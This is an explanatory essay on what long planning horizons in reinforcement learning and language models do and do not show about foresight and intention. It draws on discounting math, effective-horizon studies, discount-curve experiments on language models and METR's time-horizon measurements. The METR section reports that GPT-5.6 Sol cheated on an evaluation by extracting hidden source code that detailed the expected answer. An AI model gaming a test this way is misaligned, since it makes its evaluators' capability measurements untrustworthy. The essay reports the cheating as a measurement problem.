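# Long planning horizons in AI policies: what they do and do not imply about foresight and intention

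## Policies, rewards and the different things called a horizon

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the program observes into what it does. Today the rule is usually a neural network. Some policies act in ways that pay off only much later. For example, a chess program may give up a piece and win twenty moves afterwards. Researchers say that such a policy has a long horizon. This description easily leads to three further claims, each of which goes beyond the fact that the payoff came late: that the program looked ahead, that it wanted the win, and that it meant to bring the win about.

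A corridor of five cells is enough to raise the problem. An agent, the field's term for whatever acts, starts in the first cell, where there is a coin. It can take the coin, which is worth 0.5 and ends the run, or step right. In the second, third and fourth cells it can only step right, so its one real decision is in the first cell. The fourth step takes it to the last cell, where it receives a prize worth 1 and the run ends. After enough practice runs, the agent always steps right from the first cell instead of taking the coin.

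The agent acts well in the sense that it earns 1, where an agent that took the coin would earn 0.5. But its walk doesn't show that it passed up the coin because it foresaw the prize, since an agent that always stepped right out of blind habit would take the same steps. To say more, we need to know how the agent chooses its first step, and explaining that requires a few terms.

### States, rewards and values

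The state is the situation the agent is in, here the number of its cell, and an action is one of the moves available there. A policy maps states to actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) compare it to a set of stimulus–response rules in psychology and note that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. The definition doesn't specify how the mapping works. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) allows it to be a lookup table, a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, or something as elaborate as an explicit search.

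A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. In the corridor, the coin is worth 0.5, the prize at the last step is worth 1 and every other step is worth nothing. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode, but most training methods give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 written γ (gamma), once for each step of delay. The prize comes three moves later than the coin would, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is still more than 0.5. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, explains that discounting keeps the total finite when an interaction might go on forever and encourages the agent to reach its rewards sooner. With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts. Murphy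 calls such an agent "completely myopic", and in the corridor it would take the coin.

Rewards are a poor guide to choosing a single step, since the first three steps of the walk all earn zero. The value function instead gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there onwards. For the agent that walks right, with a discount factor of 0.9, the fourth cell has a value of 1, the third 0.9, the second 0.81 and the first about 0.73. Stepping into the second cell earns nothing, but the cell has a high value because a reward regularly follows later. A common variant assigns a value to each action in a state, so that in the first cell "take the coin" has 0.5 and "step right" has 0.73. A policy can then consist of picking the action with the higher value.

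Sutton and Barto call values predictions of reward and describe them as "farsighted" compared with rewards. Both descriptions are fair, but the prediction is a single number. The figure 0.73 sums up a future without specifying the prize, the fifth cell or the number of steps in between.

### What happens in training and what happens at decision time

During training, an algorithm runs the agent through many episodes and adjusts the policy based on the results. By the time it makes these adjustments, the prize has already arrived, so the algorithm can credit the steps that led to it without forecasting anything. Decision time is when the finished policy must choose a move from the first cell. The prize is still in the future, and the policy has only what it retains from training and what it can compute on the spot.

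What a learner can compute depends partly on whether it has a model of its environment. Sutton and Barto define a model as anything that allows inferences about how the environment will behave. For example, it might predict the next state and reward from the current state and an action. They use the word "planning" only for deciding on a course of action by considering possible future situations before experiencing them. Model-based reinforcement learning uses models and planning, while model-free reinforcement learning relies on trial and error alone. In the corridor, a model-free learner might learn only the two numbers 0.5 and 0.73. A model-based learner would also learn that a step right from the first cell leads to the second, and so on up to the prize.

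The division is not sharp. Sutton and Barto introduce their subject with a program that learns noughts and crosses. It keeps a table with one number for every position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Positions that are not yet won or lost start at 0.5, and the program gradually corrects these estimates as it plays against an opponent. On most turns it checks which position each possible move would produce and plays the move with the highest number. This requires a kind of model, because the program must use the rules to predict the result of its own move, but it has no model of its opponent.

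A model-based agent may use its model only during training, to improve its policy on simulated experience, which Sutton and Barto call background planning. Dreamer, a family of systems that Murphy describes, learns a model of its world and then trains a policy on trajectories the model generates. One version was the first system to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations, after 17 days of training. The trained policy maps a summary of what has happened so far directly to an action. MuZero, a system for board games and Atari games, also learns a model but searches through it before every move.

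*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) notes that a single network trained with purely model-free methods could still come to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activations. It calls the extent to which existing networks do this "an important open question". Knowing that the training was model-free therefore doesn't settle whether the network plans at decision time.

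At least three different kinds of agent would walk past the coin, and their behavior would look the same from outside. The first looks up cell one in a table and finds the entry "right". The second compares two values, 0.5 and 0.73, and picks the larger. The third uses a model to simulate both options, finds that going right leads to the prize, and steps right for that reason.

### Six things called a horizon

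The word "horizon" adds a confusion of its own, because people use it for at least six different quantities.

| Horizon | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | How many steps one run lasts | One step if the agent takes the coin, four if it walks |
| Objective horizon | How far into the future the training objective counts rewards | An objective that counts only the next reward favours the coin |
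| Search depth | How many moves ahead a program simulates before it acts | A chess program examines lines dozens of moves long, then plays one move |
| Behavioural horizon | The longest delay at which consequences make a difference to what the trained policy does | An agent ignores the coin when the prize is four moves away but takes it when the prize is ten moves away |
| Time span of a goal | The stretch of time over which a pursued outcome matters | Winning the approval of one's neighbours today, or of later generations |
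| Task length | How long the tasks that a system can complete would take a person | A system finishes programming jobs that take a skilled engineer an hour |

Episode length and the objective horizon are both part of the training set-up. Murphy notes that when the number of steps is fixed and known in advance, the task is a "finite horizon problem" and needs no discounting. In this standard case, without discounting, the two coincide. Otherwise they can differ by any amount. For example, an episode of a thousand steps with a discount factor of 0 has an objective horizon of one step. The designer doesn't always choose the episode length, either. The length of a conversation with a chatbot depends on what the chatbot does and how the user replies.

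Search depth is the number of steps a program looks ahead when it chooses an action. In the simplest method Murphy describes, the program builds a tree of every action and every state that might follow, to depth d, then returns the first action on the best path. The computation grows as (number of states × number of actions)^d. With three states and two actions, the tree has 6 branches at depth 1, 1,296 at depth 4 and about 60 million at depth 10. Designers therefore stop the search early and use a stored value at the point where it stops.

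So the depth of a program's search does not by itself determine how distant the rewards are that its choices serve. In the corridor, a program searching one move ahead finds that stepping right leads to the second cell. It discounts that cell's stored value of 0.81 once, to 0.73, and chooses to step right rather than take the coin, although the prize lies three moves beyond the point where the search stopped. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built in the 1990s, also combined search with learned values. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, and the program had time to look only a few steps ahead along selected lines. Sutton and Barto report that deeper search improved its moves but slowed its play. The program still had to rely on its learned values for the rest of the game.

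The behavioural horizon is a property of the trained policy, regardless of its training objective or internal workings. It also depends on what the policy would have done in other circumstances. The example in the table therefore needs two corridors, one with a near prize and one with a far prize, because we can't determine the horizon by watching the policy walk past one coin once.

A goal's time span is the only entry that presupposes a goal. Ngo and colleagues speak of "broadly-scoped goals", which can be broad in length of time, physical scale, range of tasks or application to unprecedented situations. They also expect that a goal may be broader in scope than the training that produced it. For example, a model trained to follow instructions in short dialogues might keep following them in much longer ones. A goal's time span also need not match the behavioural horizon. Someone may care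 about an outcome thirty years away but do nothing differently today because they have no idea what would affect it.

Task length is measured by how long a task takes a human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, bases the "time horizon" it publishes for new models on this measure. Task length alone does not show how much the steps of a task depend on one another. Sorting a thousand letters by postcode takes an afternoon, but how one letter is sorted has no effect on the next. Finding a fault in a large program may take just as long, but an early wrong guess can spoil all the work that follows.

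### Three inferences

The first inference is from a long horizon to foresight, on the grounds that an agent that passes up the coin for a distant prize must be using a prediction of that prize at the first cell. Anyone who starts from the objective horizon, or from task length, must first show that the trained policy's choices reach that far. Even from the behavioural horizon the inference is not obvious, as Sutton and Barto's remarks on their noughts-and-crosses player show. They write that correct play "requires planning or foresight", and their learner does learn to set traps several moves deep for a shortsighted opponent. In the same paragraph they call it striking that the learner achieves "the effects of planning and lookahead" with no model of the opponent and no search through sequences of future positions. Whether the player has foresight depends on whether the word means a kind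 of result or a way of reaching it.

The second inference goes from foresight to goals. Even if the agent correctly predicts the prize before it moves, it may not be pursuing the prize. It could predict the prize and still step right only because it always steps right. Existing definitions of "goal" differ on how the prediction must be connected to the step for the prize to count as the agent's goal.

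The third inference is from goals to intention. Walking down the corridor gets the agent the prize, but it may also wear out the carpet, and an agent with a good model would predict both with equal confidence. We ordinarily say that people intend some of the results they expect and merely put up with the rest. If the agent intends anything, we would want to know why it intends to get the prize and not to wear out the carpet.

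Each of the three claims can be meant strictly, that one thing cannot occur without the other, or loosely, that the one is evidence for the other, perhaps strong evidence, given how training works. A single counterexample defeats only the strict version. Ngo and colleagues argue for a loose version. They expect developers and training algorithms to push policies towards goal-directed planning because it is often an efficient way to use limited data, and because for humans it matters most where there are dependencies over long stretches of time. Evidence against their argument would have to come from the large networks that training actually produces, not from a lookup table that walks past a coin in a five-cell corridor.

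## The horizon of a training objective

If the agent's next rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted return that most training methods maximise is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

For any γ between 0 and 1, the weights 1, γ, γ², γ³ keep shrinking but never reach zero, so the objective counts every future reward, however distant. To give it a horizon, we have to decide where the weights become too small to matter. People choose this cutoff in at least three ways, and the resulting horizons for the same γ can differ by a factor of more than six.

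### Three ways to turn γ into a number of steps

One convention sets the horizon at 1/(1 − γ), the sum of all the weights. With γ = 0.9 the sum is 10, so an agent that earns 1 at every step forever has the same return as one that earns 1 at full weight for ten steps and then nothing. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, point out that tree-search planners usually convert a discount factor into a search depth with this formula. The objective itself has no cut-off there, since a reward ten steps away still has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

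Another convention is the half-life, the delay at which a reward counts for half as much as an immediate one. Solving γⁿ = 0.5 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln γ, which is 6.6 steps for γ = 0.9. The half-life is also the longest extra delay that the agent should accept for a reward twice as large.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a more general definition, building on earlier work by Marcus Hutter and Tor Lattimore. The ε-effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after which at most a share ε of the total discount weight remains. With ordinary discounting, the share left after k steps is γᵏ, so the horizon is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up. Setting ε to 0.5 gives the half-life again, apart from rounding, and setting it to 0.01 gives the point after which at most 1% of the weight remains.

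| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Half-life | All but 1% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 44 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 459 steps |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 steps | 2,310 steps | 15,349 steps |

The horizon of an objective with γ = 0.99 is 69, 100 or 459 steps, depending on the convention. The table also shows how sensitive the horizon is when γ is close to 1. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9997, an increase of less than 0.01, makes the horizon about 33 times longer by every convention.

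How long a step lasts depends on how often the program chooses an action. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) ran most of their Atari games at two actions per second, so 100 steps lasted 50 seconds. If the program had chosen a new action on every frame, 100 steps would have lasted less than two seconds.

Leike's definition also applies to objectives that don't use a constant γ. A constant γ gives the agent the same horizon at every step, but under other objectives the horizon changes over time. If an objective counts all rewards equally up to a fixed end date and ignores everything afterwards, its horizon shrinks as the end approaches. The horizon grows if a reward at time t has weight 1/t², with t counted from the start of the agent's life. At step t, about half of the remaining weight then lies within the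 next t steps, so the horizon is about 100 steps at step 100 and 1,000 steps at step 1,000.

### How the best policy changes with γ

In the corridor, taking the coin at the first cell is worth 0.5 whatever the discount factor γ, and walking to the prize is worth γ³. The two are equal when γ is the cube root of 0.5, about 0.794, so the best policy takes the coin below that value and walks to the prize above it.

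Every γ above 0.794 therefore leads to the same behaviour, provided training finds the best policy. By the 1/(1 − γ) convention, an agent trained with γ = 0.8 has a horizon of 5 steps and one trained with γ = 0.9997 has a horizon of 3,333. Both walk to the prize. We would need longer corridors to tell them apart. If the prize were one step further away, the agent with γ = 0.8 should take the coin, since 0.8⁴ is 0.41. The other agent should still walk to the prize if it came 2,310 steps later than the coin.

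The corridor is an example of a general result. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) cites David Blackwell's 1962 theorem that once the discount factor γ is high enough, some policy that is optimal at that value stays optimal at every higher one. How high γ must be depends on the task. Raising it beyond that point lengthens the horizon of the objective without changing the best behaviour.

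Before that point, raising γ does not necessarily make behaviour steadily more patient. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives successive rewards of 0, 50 and −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ².

| γ | Left | Right | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
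| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |

The right branch has the higher discounted return only when γ is between about 0.276 and 0.724. With a smaller γ, the gain of 50 is too heavily discounted to exceed 10. With a larger γ, the later loss cancels most of the gain. An agent that goes left might therefore have an objective with a very short horizon or a long one.

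Samiei and colleagues also describe a fork where the right branch gives a reward of 200 after a delay of four steps. Its value is 200γ⁴, which exceeds the left branch's 10 whenever γ is above about 0.473, so the best choice switches only once as γ increases. By Descartes' rule of signs, a theorem about polynomials, the best choice can switch no more often than the step-by-step differences between the branches' rewards change sign. In this fork, subtracting the left branch's rewards from the right branch's gives a loss followed by a gain, which is one sign change. In the fork with the later penalty, it gives a loss of 10, a gain of 50 and a loss of 50, which is two.

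A longer horizon thus favours patience when the choice is between a sacrifice now and a gain later, as in the corridor, but it may not when gains and losses alternate. A mine that costs money to open, earns money for some years and then costs money to clean up has the same pattern as the fork with the penalty.

### Planning with a shorter horizon than the one that counts

The horizon that defines success can also differ from the one that an algorithm uses to find a policy. Jiang and colleagues call these the evaluation horizon and the planning horizon. The problem fixes the evaluation horizon, but the designer can choose the planning horizon. For example, Khetarpal and colleagues note that Atari researchers score agents without discounting but typically train them with a γ below 1.

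Researchers have traditionally planned with a shorter horizon because it takes less computation. When the model of the environment is accurate, a shorter horizon can produce a worse policy. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, looks for features of a task that limit how much worse the policy can be.

Jiang and colleagues (2015) show that a shorter horizon can produce a better policy when the agent has to estimate its model from limited data. Their agent counts how often each action led to each state, treats those frequencies as the true probabilities and computes the best policy for them. Over a long horizon, errors in the estimates add up along the planned path, so the agent may choose a policy that looks good only because of accidents in the data. This is overfitting, as when a statistician fits a complicated curve to a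 few points.

The comparison with overfitting is fairly exact. Suppose the rewards are fixed but the environment could respond to actions in any way. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each state can be optimal, barring ties. As γ rises, the set of policies that could be optimal never shrinks. With ten states and two actions, it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, as long as some states offer larger rewards than others. A larger set gives the algorithm more chances to pick a policy that merely fits the noise.

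Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the reward that the agent loses by following its computed policy instead of the truly optimal one. With high probability, the loss is no more than the sum of two terms:

- **Shortsightedness:** Rₘₐₓ × [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)]
- **Model error:** 2Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ)² × √[ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n]

Here Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward. γ_eval is the discount factor used for evaluation, and γ is the one used for planning. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

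The shortsightedness term is the difference between the two horizons, so it falls to zero when they match. The model-error term grows with the square of the planning horizon. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this term by at least 100, and halving it takes four times as much data. With little data, the sum of the two terms is therefore smallest at some intermediate γ. Since the sum is only an upper limit on the loss, this doesn't prove that a short horizon is better in any particular task.

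Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions each, and evaluated every policy with γ = 0.99. The agents estimated their models from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. On average, the best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but it stayed below about 0.65. By the 1/(1 − γ) convention, agents evaluated over a horizon of 100 steps did best when they planned over a horizon of about three. These tasks probably favour short horizons, because each action leads at random to one of five states and its effects soon fade. Planning over so few steps would reduce performance more in tasks where an early mistake has lasting consequences.

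The pattern also appears in larger problems where the planner searches a limited number of moves ahead. In RockSample, a standard test problem with episodes lasting hundreds of steps, Jiang and colleagues found that an intermediate search depth always earned the highest return, and that the best depth increased as the planner sampled more possible futures. In *HaM-World* (2026), which tests planning with a learned neural model on four control tasks, the best look-ahead was between 6 and 14 steps. Extending the look-ahead from the usual 6 steps to 20 reduced the return on three of the four tasks, by 8.8% to 85.8%.

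Even agents with no model can do best with a short training horizon. Samiei and colleagues trained simple learners to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid, with up to 5,000 steps per episode. Total reward was highest with a discount factor of about 0.94 when the rewards lay in tight clusters and 0.97 when they were more spread out, which correspond to horizons of only 16 and 32 steps. The experiment is small, but it is another case where the discount factor in the training code is a poor guide to the length of time the designers care about.

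Some horizons in the code matter only in training. *HaM-World* points out that this is true of the 15-step "imagination horizon" in the official configuration of DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer.

### How much look-ahead a task needs

Laidlaw and colleagues show that a learner can often find a reward 100 steps away without considering sequences of 100 actions. They measure a task's difficulty by its effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that a learner must search exhaustively if it judges everything afterwards by playing at random. Other work uses the same or similar terms for different quantities. Leike's effective horizon is a property of the discounting rather than of the task, and Samiei and colleagues use the phrase for 1/(1 − γ). *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines an "effective planning horizon" as the window beyond which more information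 about the future adds no profit.

One study collected 155 tasks without any randomness, drawn from Atari games, a set of computer-generated games called Procgen, and small grid worlds. It limited each task to between 10 and 200 steps so that every state could be listed and the exact value of every action computed. In about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if all its later actions were random.

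This works because random play still contains information. An action that puts the agent in a better position often leads to a higher average score even when the agent plays badly afterwards. Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple learning algorithm on this idea:

1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
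3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, move on to the next time step and repeat.

For a task with A actions and T time steps, the algorithm needs T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience, which equals T² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the smallest value of the exponent, k + log_A m, for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. With three actions, playing out each sequence randomly nine times instead of once adds 2 to the exponent, the same as searching two steps deeper.

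The corridor has an effective horizon of 1. The learner tries the coin and gets 0.5. It then tries stepping right, after which even random play leads to the prize, because there is no other way to go. One trial of each action is enough. If the second, third and fourth cells each have a trapdoor, the agent can either step right or fall and end the run with nothing. Random play from the second cell then reaches the prize only one time in eight, for an average of 0.125, so the coin looks better. Although the prize is no farther away, the learner now has to try sequences of at least three moves before walking looks as good as the coin.

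Laidlaw and colleagues compare their measure with an older one, the effective planning window, which is the number of steps a learner must search if it ignores all later rewards. In the corridor without trapdoors, the window is 4, since a learner that counts only the next three rewards leaves out the prize. The effective horizon was smaller than the effective planning window in 82% of the 155 tasks, and the gap can be very large. If a task rewards each correct action but withholds all the rewards until the end, the window covers the entire episode, while the effective horizon stays about as short as if the rewards had come immediately.

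The measure also predicts how real algorithms perform. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with PPO and DQN, two widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms. For PPO, the rank correlation between predicted and actual amounts of training was 0.81 using the effective horizon and 0.69 using the planning window. The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2, and both algorithms solved them in fewer than 1.5 million steps of experience. In the worst case, a task of that length could require about 10²⁵ steps.

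Reaching a distant payoff can still require a lot of look-ahead. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. The 82% figure also comes from short tasks with no randomness. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to versions of the same tasks with some randomness and finds a similar link between the effective horizon and PPO's success.

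Learned values can also replace a deeper search, as they do in TD-Gammon. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner of this kind. In one test, it did much better looking 5 steps ahead than 1, but looking 9 steps ahead eventually gave the same performance as 5.

The algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues does all of its search during training, by actually trying the actions. The finished policy can be a plain list of moves, one for each time step. An agent that follows this list gets the same return, for any value of γ, as an agent that chooses the same moves by simulating their consequences. The horizon of the objective therefore cannot favour either agent. Which one training produces depends on other factors, such as the design of the network, the learning algorithm and the situations the agent meets in training.

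## Measuring how far ahead a trained policy's choices reach

A memorised list of moves can earn the same return as a simulation, so the training objective cannot show how far a finished policy's choices reach. For that we have to examine the policy. Its behavioural horizon is the longest delay at which consequences make a difference to what it does. However, "make a difference" has two readings:

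- **The training reading:** a consequence at delay k matters if training with a different consequence at that delay would have produced a policy that acts differently.
- **The decision-time reading:** a consequence at delay k matters if the finished policy, with no further training, acts differently when that consequence changes.

The corridor agent that uses a table looks up cell one and finds the entry "right". If the prize had been worth 0.2 throughout training, the entry would be "take the coin", so on the training reading the prize matters to the agent's first step. On the decision-time reading it makes no difference, because the agent still walks right if we lower the prize to 0.2 after training and leave the table unchanged.

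The decision-time reading applies only when the agent can observe something that tracks the prize's current value, because an agent that observes only its cell number can't react to a prize that changes out of sight. Suppose a sign in the first cell shows that value. If the agent walks to the prize when the sign shows 1 and takes the coin when it shows 0.2, its horizon extends to the prize. It may still do this without predicting anything, because an agent trained in many corridors with different signs may have stored a value for each sign. Tests of foresight therefore have to change outcomes in ways that training did not cover.

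A consequence can also affect a policy's choice even if it played no role in training. If someone describes the corridor to a language model and asks which way to go, the answer may depend on the prize in the description, even though this corridor never appeared in the model's training.

On both readings, the horizon depends on the size of the rewards. With a coin worth 0.5 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, training favours walking to a prize worth 1 over taking the coin only if the prize comes at most 6 moves later. If the prize is worth 100, the limit is 50 moves. A behavioural horizon therefore means little unless we also know the reward sizes.

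### The choice test

One way to measure the horizon is to raise the value of the coin until the agent takes it. Suppose the agent walks past every coin worth less than 0.6 and takes every coin worth more. If it weighs discounted rewards, the two options are equal at 0.6, so γ³ = 0.6 and γ ≈ 0.843, which gives a half-life of about 4 steps.

An experimenter can test the training reading by training a new agent for each coin value, or the decision-time reading by showing different coins to one finished agent. In the first test, as long as training finds the best policy, the coin value at which the agents switch only recovers the γ that the designer chose. In the second, the agent with the table would never switch. It would walk past a coin worth 2 to reach a prize worth 1, which implies a γ of 1.26, an impossible value for a discount factor. Raising the coin's value above the prize's therefore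 tests whether an agent that keeps walking is patient or just doesn't respond to the coin.

One observed choice provides little information about γ, since an agent with any γ above 0.794 walks past a coin worth 0.5. If the same agent walks past a coin worth 0.55 but takes one worth 0.65, its γ lies between 0.819 and 0.866. In the fork with the later penalty, going left is consistent with both a low γ and a high one.

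Good performance can be just as uninformative about how far ahead a policy's choices reach. Samiei and colleagues also trained agents to reach a goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava cells that each subtracted 0.1 points. Horizons between 32 and 512 steps gave the best results.

A switch at 0.6 also has explanations other than discounting. The agent might not discount at all but value the prize less than we assumed, or it might treat every extra step as a cost. A second corridor, in which the prize comes six moves later than the coin, separates these explanations:

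| Explanation | Switch when the prize comes 3 moves later | Switch when it comes 6 moves later |
|---|---|---|
| The agent values the prize at 1 and has γ = 0.843 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| The agent values the prize at 0.6 and does not discount | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The agent values the prize at 1, does not discount and counts each extra step as a cost of 0.133 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The second corridor helps only because the table considers just three explanations. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer rewards from behaviour, cannot in general recover the reward and the discount factor together. For any policy, we can define a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal under this reward for every γ from 0 to 0.99. More observations of the same policy don't help, because they all fit this reward. To estimate γ, we have to assume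 something about what the agent values. The rewards in the training code are a natural assumption, but the trained policy may not value outcomes in the same proportions.

Testing a network on values it never saw in training causes a further problem. Suppose the network receives the coin's value as an input, but every coin in training was worth 0.5. Training then never corrected its response to a coin worth 0.8. A switch at 0.6 might show only how the network generalises to new numbers, and another network that behaved identically in training might switch at 0.9. Training with many different coin values avoids this, but the network may then learn the right response to each value separately, so the switch would again reflect the γ in the training code.

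### Asking language models to choose between sooner and later

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) offered models $1,000 now or between 0.5 and 30 times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 for a delay of a year, the model gives money a year away half the weight of money now. The weights at all the delays form a discount curve.

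Mazeika and colleagues compared two shapes for this curve. Exponential discounting, the usual kind, has a constant γ. In hyperbolic discounting, the weight after n months is 1/(1 + kn), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, closely followed a hyperbola, and hyperbolas fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. People also tend to discount hyperbolically.

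Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value. The hyperbolic shape of the discount curve is weak evidence for this, because a hyperbola can be steep. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per month gives money a year away only 8% of its full weight, while exponential discounting with a monthly γ of 0.95 gives it 54%. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models with inconsistent discount curves from the main analysis, so the result doesn't describe language models in general.

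Studies have reached opposite results on whether language models discount future rewards more steeply than people do. *LLM economicus* (2024) used sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse with a standard 27-question test. Its models had discount rates (k) below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. A reward therefore lost half its weight after more than 200 days for the models and about 77 days for people. The two studies used different models, delays and questions, any of which might explain the disagreement.

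The wording of the prompt can also change the answer. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's choices shift between prompts that favour the future and prompts that favour the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

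Some models may have no stable discount rate. A model that trades off money against delay should be more willing to wait when the extra payment is larger and less willing when the delay is longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. They wrote 960 prompts offering $20,000 in 6 months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in 10 years. Some prompts set a deadline of between one and five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. On those prompts, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the 10-year option 47–53% of the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options, and the size of the reward had almost no effect. When the prompt gave no deadline, the model's preference was stable even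 if the researchers swapped the order. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude models chose correctly 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

Qwen3-4B shows that a stable stated preference doesn't guarantee that a model can use information about time. Even a model that passes the deadline test may not act the way it answers, because it neither receives the money nor has to wait for it. It may be repeating what people have written about saving and interest rates. The results can also depend on the kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing lives in one country above those in another, although its choices between many pairs of outcomes imply that it does.

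These experiments come closest to the decision-time reading, since they vary a consequence and check whether a trained model's answer changes. However, the delay is only described in the prompt. A model that says it would wait ten years for $500,000 might still, when writing software, skip a quick test that would save an hour of debugging later.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures what models do on actual tasks, but it answers a different question. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that lists its results, describes the procedure:

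1. Skilled professionals attempt each task. METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task.
2. An AI agent attempts each task, normally six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. METR also publishes an 80% horizon.

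The suite contains more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In March 2026, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* a horizon of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

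The uncertainty is already large below that limit. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR more often has to estimate how long people would need to complete them. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Cheating also makes horizon estimates uncertain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

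The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons themselves by 2.3.

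The results also depend on the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria. The human times come from people with no background knowledge of the project, so an experienced employee would probably be faster. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend suggests.

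METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

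### Why a long time horizon does not show look-ahead

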